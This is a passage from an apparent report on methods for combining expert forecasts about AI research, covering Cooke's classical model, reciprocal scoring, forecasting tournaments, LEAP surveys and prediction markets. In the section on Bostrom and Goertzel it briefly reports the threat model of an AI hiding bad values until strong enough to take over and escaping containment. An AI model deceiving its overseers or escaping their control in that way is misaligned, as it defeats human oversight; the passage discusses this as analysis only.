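Extremising is also risky when experts belong to rival schools. Supporters of attention and supporters of recurrence may know the same experiments but disagree about what the results mean. In that case, they have no private evidence to combine. Extremising still turns the geometric mean of 19% into 3%, even though two of the five experts think the design will probably succeed.

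### Cooke's classical model

An organiser can also test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's *classical model*, in which experts forecast quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. To test them, the organiser includes *seed questions* whose answers are already known or soon will be. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

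The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's record would be if their percentiles were right. Let *s<sub>k</sub>* be the share of the *M* seed answers that fall in interval *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* the expected share. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the score as

$$\text{Cal}=\Pr\left(\chi^2_3 > 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

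where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the standard yardstick for a gap of this kind. With ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss one answer on each side can get 0.83, the highest possible score. Missing two on each side lowers it to 0.10, and missing three on each side to 0.002.

These scores are fairly crude. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges and differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts a correct answer equal to the median as falling below it. They advise against reading much into differences between scores when both are above about 0.05.

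A calibrated expert can still be useless if their ranges are enormous, so the model also has an information score. If *r<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the whole plausible range that interval *k* covers, then

$$\text{Inf}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless their calibration score is below a cut-off α:

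$$w_i \propto \begin{cases}\text{Cal}_i\times\text{Inf}_i & \text{if } \text{Cal}_i\ge\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002, and the first has an information score of 0.55 while the others have 1.1. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, the first expert gets about 80% of the weight and the second about 20%. The third gets none because, although as precise as the second, they are too often wrong. In practice, the organiser tries different cut-offs and chooses the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information.

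The calibration cut-off can exclude most of a panel. In earlier studies, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with fewer than 7% of the combined forecasts.

The organiser has to average the experts' whole distributions rather than their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

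### Whether the weights help on new questions

Weights should be tested on questions that weren't used to set them, because an organiser can always find weights that would have worked on the seed questions. The quantities that experts forecast in these studies are rarely observed later, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies and found that performance weights did better in 42.

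The size of the gain is harder to judge, partly because the comparison uses the same score that performance weighting tries to maximise. On that score, the product of calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights by a factor of 1.63 on average across the 49 studies. Their mean calibration was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights), but their forecasts were about twice as informative, which roughly means ranges half as wide. This helps a funder who wants narrower ranges a lot, but not one who mainly wants to avoid surprises.

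The gain from performance weighting looks smaller for single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' medians as their benchmark. Its typical error was 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights. They call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means that performance weighting reduced the error by 39%. Equal weighting of distributions reduced it by 32%, so the error with performance weighting was only about 12% lower than with equal weighting. Even 12% may overstate the gain, because the weights seem to have been based on the same seed questions used to score the forecasts.

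Earlier tests were mixed. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others, a test that Colson and Cooke consider biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed equally often on each side. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail as a test, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test makes performance weights look worse than they are.

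That is a good argument against the earlier tests, but Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both favourable evaluations. The results also varied widely between studies. In Colson and Cooke's comparison, the ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5.

The weights can also be unstable. In one study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it depending on the set.

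There is better evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, which would make no difference to a panel's scores if performance were just luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. But the researchers also estimated that about a fifth of the panels might have no differences in skill.

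### Seed questions for AI research

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the same subject as the main questions, with answers that nobody knows yet. They treat questions on a neighbouring subject with existing answers as a last resort. A panel on language-model architectures could use the examples in the table.

| | Answer due soon | Answer exists but is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | The score of a forthcoming hybrid on a named long-document benchmark | The gap in error between matched recurrent and attention models in a laboratory's internal experiment |
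| Neighbouring subject | The number of memory chips shipped next quarter | The effect of replacing attention in an unreleased image model |

AI research is a good source of seed questions because benchmark scores and results from small experiments appear constantly. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, and an organiser could collect that many within a few months. The main difficulty is that employees of a large laboratory may already know the result of an "unpublished" experiment, in which case their narrow, accurate ranges would reflect access rather than judgement. The organiser should ask several laboratories for results and exclude each participant's answers about their own employer.

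Skill on these questions may not carry over to long-range claims about approaches. Next month's benchmark score depends mostly on recent trends, while results in 2032 also depend on budgets, hardware and ideas nobody has had yet. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill transfers between kinds of task, and cite studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. They also say that a version of the classical model for yes-or-no events has had few applications and needs many more seed questions. The classical model is therefore better suited to forecasting what share of 2028's models will be hybrids than whether recurrence will win.

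Bad results on seed questions are probably more informative than good ones. Someone whose 90% ranges miss six of ten benchmark scores next month is unlikely to be well calibrated about outcomes six years away. An expert who does well may still be biased about their own approach, so the seed questions should cover both each participant's own approach and its rivals. A recurrence researcher might be accurate about attention but consistently too hopeful about recurrence, and giving all their forecasts a single weight would hide that difference.

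### The surprisingly popular answer

Another method can favour a well-informed minority without seed questions. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each participant answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The organiser then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

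Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average the participants predict that 75% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, at 40% against a predicted 25%, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others will make the obvious mistake, while people who answer yes mostly expect everyone to agree with them.

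Prelec and colleagues tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. But all these questions already had answers that some participants might know, whereas nobody knows which design will lead in 2030. The method could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a widely praised benchmark result depended on a flaw in the test.

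The way an organiser recruits a panel can also make an answer look surprisingly popular. Suppose supporters of recurrence make up 20% of the field but half of a balanced panel. If participants predict the panel's votes from the makeup of the field, recurrence will look surprisingly popular whether or not its supporters know anything the others don't. The method therefore needs a roughly representative sample, or participants who know how the organiser chose the panel.

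Most of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. The surprisingly popular answer was therefore that AGI would not arrive by 2029, a forecast that can't be scored yet.

### Combining Bostrom and Goertzel

When only two experts disagree, an organiser can combine their views on each part of an argument before combining their conclusions. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) does this for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about the danger from AI that far exceeds human abilities. The paper's model multiplies the probabilities of six conditions for a catastrophe, with three set to 100% for simplicity.

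| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values could hide them until it was strong enough to take over, while Goertzel thinks it would give itself away before it learned to lie well. They also disagree about how hard it is to instil human values, which Bostrom considers very difficult and Goertzel less so. Finally, Bostrom expects an AI to preserve its goals, while Goertzel suggests that highly intelligent minds may converge on shared values.

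Multiplying Bostrom's numbers gives a 51% chance of catastrophe, and multiplying Goertzel's gives 10%. To combine them, Baum and colleagues took a weighted average for each condition and multiplied the results:

$$0.51 \times 0.55 \times 0.905 \approx 0.25$$

Equal weights give almost the same answer, 26%, because Baum and colleagues' weights favour Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the third.

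But averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's final probabilities gives 31%. Averaging their probabilities for each condition separately treats the three disputes as unrelated, so Bostrom could be right about deception and Goertzel about goals. Averaging the final probabilities assumes that one of them is right about everything. If being right about one condition makes someone more likely to be right about the others, the answer is between the two results.

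Baum and colleagues chose all these numbers based on what Bostrom and Goertzel had written, and present them mainly as an illustration. They warn that both experts could be wrong and that 25% is probably too high, since one of the conditions given a probability of 100% is far from certain. Goertzel commented on a draft and had previously written the AGI-09 survey with Baum, so the team wasn't completely detached when it chose the weights. Asking Bostrom and Goertzel for their own probabilities would have been a better test of the method.

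The separate conditions are still more useful than the total. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the fivefold gap between the two experts comes from their disagreement over whether people will fail to make an AI's goals safe, and only about a tenth from containment. The conditions also affect what to do. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists working on a single international project, while Goertzel argues that an AI would be safer if it interacted with many people. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement could make an AI easier to contain but harder to teach human values, a trade-off that is not visible in the combined 25%.

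The same method would work for a dispute about a new AI design. Suppose its proponent puts the three stages at 80% for small-scale success, 70% for large-scale success and 60% for adoption, while a critic puts them at 40%, 30% and 20%. Their overall forecasts are 34% and 2%. An organiser might trust the proponent more about small experiments and the critic more about what laboratories will adopt, and so give the proponent's forecasts weights of 80%, 50% and 20% across the three stages, with the remainder going to the critic's. The combined stages are then 72%, 50% and 28%, and the overall forecast is 10%. Seed questions about each stage would give the organiser a better basis for those weights than personal impressions of the two researchers.

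## Forecasting tournaments, panels and markets, and how accurate they have been

Weighting experts by their past accuracy requires many settled forecasts from each expert, which organisers usually collect through a forecasting tournament. The organiser publishes a list of questions, each with a deadline and a rule for settling it. Participants enter probabilities and revise them as news arrives. Once a question settles, the organiser scores each person's forecasts, often averaging over the days the question was open so that being right early counts for more. Someone who answers only easy questions will get a misleadingly good Brier score, so a fair ranking compares people on the questions they have in common.

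### Why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts

Suppose a participant believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. The Brier score will be (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so the participant expects

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same whatever the participant reports. The other term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score. Misreporting raises the expected score by the square of the distortion, so a proponent who adds five percentage points to every forecast about their own approach raises their average score by only 0.0025.

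Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the organiser used the unsquared gap, someone who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*r* for reporting a probability of *r*, and would do best by reporting 100%.

Prizes can also reward people for misreporting their beliefs, even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose ten people all believe 70% on a tournament's only question, and the best score wins $1,000. If everyone reports 70%, they tie and get $100 each. Someone who reports 75% instead wins the whole prize if the event happens, so their expected winnings are $700. With a hundred questions the incentive to exaggerate is weaker, but people in the middle of the rankings still have little to lose by making bold forecasts. Paying everyone according to their score avoids the problem, though the payment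 for any one question is then small.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

Much of the evidence on choosing and improving forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The project took part in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast elections, conflicts and other geopolitical events, and most of the questions were settled within a year. The researchers randomly assigned people to be trained or not, and to work alone or in teams, so they could measure how training and teamwork affected accuracy.

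Less than an hour of training in techniques such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates improved accuracy by roughly 10%. People who shared information and questioned one another's reasoning in teams also did better than people working alone. The project then grouped its most accurate forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. Most of today's superforecasters qualified by finishing a year of this tournament in the top 2%, and the others earned the title on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

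Some of the top 2% in any large tournament will have been lucky, and luck shouldn't last. This top 2% stayed unusually accurate over several years, so most of them probably had real skill, but they showed it on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly. The forecasting training should carry over to questions about AI research, since base rates matter there too. Selecting the best forecasters is harder to copy, because an organiser can't identify the top 2% on research approaches until a large group has answered dozens of questions and the outcomes are known.

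### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to forecasting catastrophes that may be decades away, because feedback comes slowly and there are few good proxies for the final outcome. The same problems apply to a question about the leading AI design of 2040. *Reciprocal scoring* addresses them by using another group's forecast in place of the missing outcome. Each participant gives their own probability and also predicts the median forecast of, say, a panel of experts. The organiser can score that prediction as soon as the panel has answered.

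If a participant reports *r*, the panel's median is *m*, and the penalty is (*r* − *m*)², the algebra for the Brier score shows that the best report is the value the participant expects *m* to have. The method assumes that the panel is careful and well informed. If it is, a participant who works hard to predict its median will end up working hard on the question itself.

Paying forecasters to predict a panel's answer gives them no reward for information the panel lacks. Suppose a researcher has seen an unpublished experiment and gives a recurrent design a 60% chance of success, but expects a panel that hasn't seen it to say 20%. The most profitable prediction is 20%. The organiser still learns about the 60% estimate, but hasn't paid anyone to get it right. The "surprisingly popular" method asks for the same two numbers, but uses them to look for knowledge that most of the group lacks. Predictions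 can also become circular when two groups predict each other. If each expects the other to say 5%, then predicting 5% earns the most, even if everyone privately believes 30%.

The 2022 tournament described below used reciprocal scoring for outcomes after 2030. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, but superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. People with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among experts, the figures were 0.24%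 for the top fifth, which was only five people, and 3% overall. If reciprocal scores track accuracy on distant questions, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Some evidence suggests they do so on short-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether they do for forecasts to 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest specialised in one of these subjects. They worked first alone, then in a team from their own group, then in a team that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The institute awarded prizes for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast better. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged on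 the largest risks, which led to the institute's 2023 project on cruxes.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate tournament groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

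On AI the two groups were not equal. The table shows how much probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
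| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82 (lower is better). Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

The experts' more accurate AI forecasts don't necessarily mean that they understood AI better. They also expected more from climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists who are generally hopeful about technology would produce this pattern without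 any special insight into AI. The four AI results also aren't independent tests, because they all reflect the surprising speed at which language models improved.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which simple rules predict well. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule. An organiser should therefore include both rules as extra participants to find out whether the panel improves on them.

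Short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to people's views on long-run risk. The institute had hoped the settled questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but so far they have not. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP and its vote on AGI

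The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Only 20 of the industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel is well suited to questions about AI's effects on society, but relatively few of its members build large models.

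Profession made little difference to forecasts in the first three rounds, or "waves". When the institute compared each pair of professions on each suitable question, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant gap, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individuals disagreed much more than professions did. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. An organiser who reported only the spread of best guesses would miss about half of the variation.

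*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's members will vote, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert put the chance of such a vote at 80%. Asked to assume that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050.

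These dates are easy to misread because they assume the vote will happen. The answers give an 80% chance that it ever happens and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance of the vote happening by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

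A vote gives an answer even when experts can't agree on a test for AGI, and 339 judges are harder for an interested party to influence than one. But the institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so the later dates would be meaningful only if someone kept the panel going for decades and chose its new members.

In the same wave, panellists forecast the length of software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time. The evaluation group METR measures this length in hours of a human expert's time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth that the panel had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

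The wave also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is close to asking which research approach matters. The institute's published highlights don't include the answers. Turning them into forecasts would be worthwhile, and LEAP has done something similar before. It asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then used the most common replies to build a question for the following wave. If many panellists said that AGI needs models that keep learning after training, for instance, LEAP could ask panellists in the next wave for the probability that a leading model will do so by 2030, and for the probability of AGI by 2040 if one does and if none does.

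### What the "rapid progress" question asked

LEAP's first wave presented three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Forum readers objected on two grounds.

Panellists had to consider which of three scenarios would *best match* the world, so a scenario could be the best match without coming true. If AI hardly improved, "slow progress" would be the closest, even though that scenario includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. Yarrow Bouchard, who raised this point, thought the slow scenario was so ambitious that it could have pushed people's answers towards faster progress.

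The other objection is more serious. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows, the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. That is a forecast of a vote share, and a vote share isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Their best forecast of the vote share is

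$$0.23\times 0.9+0.77\times 0.2\approx 36\%$$

On the same assumptions, someone who answers 23% believes the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP squares the errors, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by their probabilities. If LEAP used absolute errors instead, the same panellist should answer 20%, the more likely of the two results.

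Few people work this out while taking a survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering a different question from the one asked, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

The institute corrected its text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's designers, defended the question's design. Karger argued that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The design also separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what they expect their colleagues to say. Karger added that the report's main findings rest on several kinds of evidence and don't depend on this question. titotal accepted much of this, but wanted LEAP to ask for people's own probabilities as well. That seems right, and it would take one extra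 line. An organiser who asks a panel whether "state-space models will have succeeded" should likewise collect each member's own probability alongside a forecast of the vote.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The table adds several LEAP forecasts to Todd's examples.

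| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| The same score in 2030 | 75% (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2030 | 33% (median LEAP expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
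| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of the order of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd himself gave the last of these a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts had put the chance above 81%, and another quarter had put it below 30%.

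The programming result is less solid than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* credits it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecaster could be badly wrong because of two or three problems.

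Comparisons like Todd's also favour optimists, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low by 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030 is over. One of Todd's forecasts, which put frontier AI revenue at $225 billion by the end of 2026, may yet prove too high. But this bias doesn't easily explain the size of the errors on FrontierMath, or why results had by the summer already passed forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd also notes that forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment so far were right.

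Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts being too slow. The first was hedging between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was treating every point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, when going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Each mistake affects many questions at once, so many wrong forecasts can come from a single error.

An earlier record is more favourable to forecasters. Metaculus reviewed its settled yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the crowd's Brier score was 0.207. It rejected a critic's description of this score as near chance, and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. But the score alone is hard to interpret unless we know how often the answer was yes. If 30% of the events happened, someone who forecast 30% on every question would score 0.21.

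### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and an organiser could get their answers to a thousand questions in an afternoon. Metaculus (2026) compared teams of its best human forecasters with teams of the best bots on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. The humans led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in early 2025 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means the humans typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the bots did, for example 60% when the bots gave 50%.

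In May 2026 Metaculus ranked its professionals ahead of every individual bot, and a straight-line projection had simple bots overtaking them around June 2027. Teams of the best bots caught up sooner. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

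A second comparison, ForecastBench, is harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported that AI had caught up with superforecasters. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than the price they were shown. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons, though the superforecasters' median and one AI system came close. Copying the price would have matched the best of them, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement. Forecasters judging a new AI design usually have no well-traded price to copy.

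Metaculus's bot-makers have also shown that the correction described in the first section works when there is enough data. Metaculus fitted a curve to earlier forecasts and their outcomes, then used it to adjust new probabilities, which improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Averaging several runs and explicitly working out a base rate also help. People forecasting research approaches could use the same techniques, but fitting the curve requires a few hundred settled questions.

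### Pace and approach

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how fast AI improves rather than what makes it improve. For example, forecasters' scores on the Olympiad question did not depend on which of two rival approaches to mathematical reasoning worked. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level with a system that wrote proofs in a formal language a computer could check. A year later, general language models reached gold level by writing proofs in ordinary prose. A companion question, "If AI wins gold, will the system have written its proofs in a formal language?", would have made the tournament informative about approaches with almost no extra effort.

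Other exercises also lack forecasts about research approaches that can be scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which about half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research and the rest covered effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. The closest thing in Todd's review is the March 2025 claim that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building them into agents. This is a substantial claim about methods, and Todd says that all four have worked so far. But Todd gave no probability for it and no rule for deciding when one of the four has stopped working, so it can't be scored alongside the forecasts that went wrong.

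Fast progress on benchmarks is indirect evidence against the view that current methods had run out of room to improve. People who were sure of that view should have predicted slow progress, and lost points when it was fast. But the pace of progress can't help us choose between approaches whose supporters all expected fast progress, such as attention and its hybrids.

### Markets on research results

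In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Researchers have tested such markets on scientific findings by running *replication markets*, in which they give each scientist a small sum to trade on whether published experiments will produce the same result when another team repeats them. Trading ends before the repeats are finished.

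*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated. The final market price correctly indicated whether a finding would replicate (above 50% if so, below if not) for 73% of them, and a survey of the same kind of participants was right for 71%. The market prices were clearly informative, but they were barely more accurate than the average survey answer. A survey is also cheaper to run, and its organiser can ask for reasons.

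These conditions suit a market. The answer arrives within months, the rule for settling bets is strict, and traders can check the original paper for a small sample or a barely significant result. Questions about research approaches usually have vaguer rules and take longer to settle, and fewer people know enough to trade on them.

#### Thin trading

When hardly anyone trades, a price can stay wrong for months, as probably happened with the Transformer wager. Someone who knows better needs another person to bet against. The economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* removes that need by having the organiser take the other side of every trade. If a trader moves the price from *q* to *r*, their profit is

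$$b\ln\frac{r}{q}\ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

where *b* sets the stakes. Like the Brier score, the rule is proper: a trader who believes *p* expects the largest profit from moving the price to exactly *p*. With *b* = $100, someone who believes 80% and finds the price at 50% stands to win $47 or lose $92, and expects to gain about $19. An organiser who opens the market at 50% can lose no more than *b* ln 2, or $69, however many people trade.

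An expected gain of $19 won't persuade an engineer to spend a day studying a new design. With *b* = $10,000 the expected gain is about $1,900, and the organiser could lose at most about $6,900, which a funder deciding on a training run could easily afford. Small stakes also make the price cheap to manipulate. If the right price for a start-up's design is 20% and the start-up pushes it to 50%, it loses only $19 on average when *b* is $100, which would be little to pay for the publicity. Larger stakes make manipulation more expensive and correcting it more profitable.

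SciCast, a market on science and technology that George Mason University ran in the mid-2010s with IARPA funding, used a version of this rule. It also linked related questions, so traders could bet on one event assuming another happened, and the software adjusted both prices to keep them consistent. This is especially useful for disputes about research approaches, because traders can bet on a design's merit separately from its chance of being funded. However, each extra condition spreads the same few traders across more prices.

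#### Long horizons

A distant deadline discourages even well-informed traders, because they have to lock up their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if recurrence wins, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is then worth 61 cents today, so a trader who is sure that the probability is 80% should pay at most 49 cents for Yes and at most 12 cents for No. If the price of Yes is anywhere between 49 and 88 cents, that trader has no reason to buy and hold either side, and the price doesn't show whether traders think the chance is 55% or 80%. With a one-year deadline, that range is only 76 to 81 cents.

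Traders can sell a contract before it settles, so they may still buy if they expect others to come round to their view within a year or two. An organiser can also pay interest on the stakes. A simpler option is to choose questions that settle sooner. For example, a laboratory that publishes a new design usually reports that the design beats a Transformer of the same size. Traders could bet on whether an independent team will get the same result within six months. Replication markets have handled similar questions, and the answers would soon give both the traders and the laboratories a track record.

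## Predicting which of two research ideas will work better

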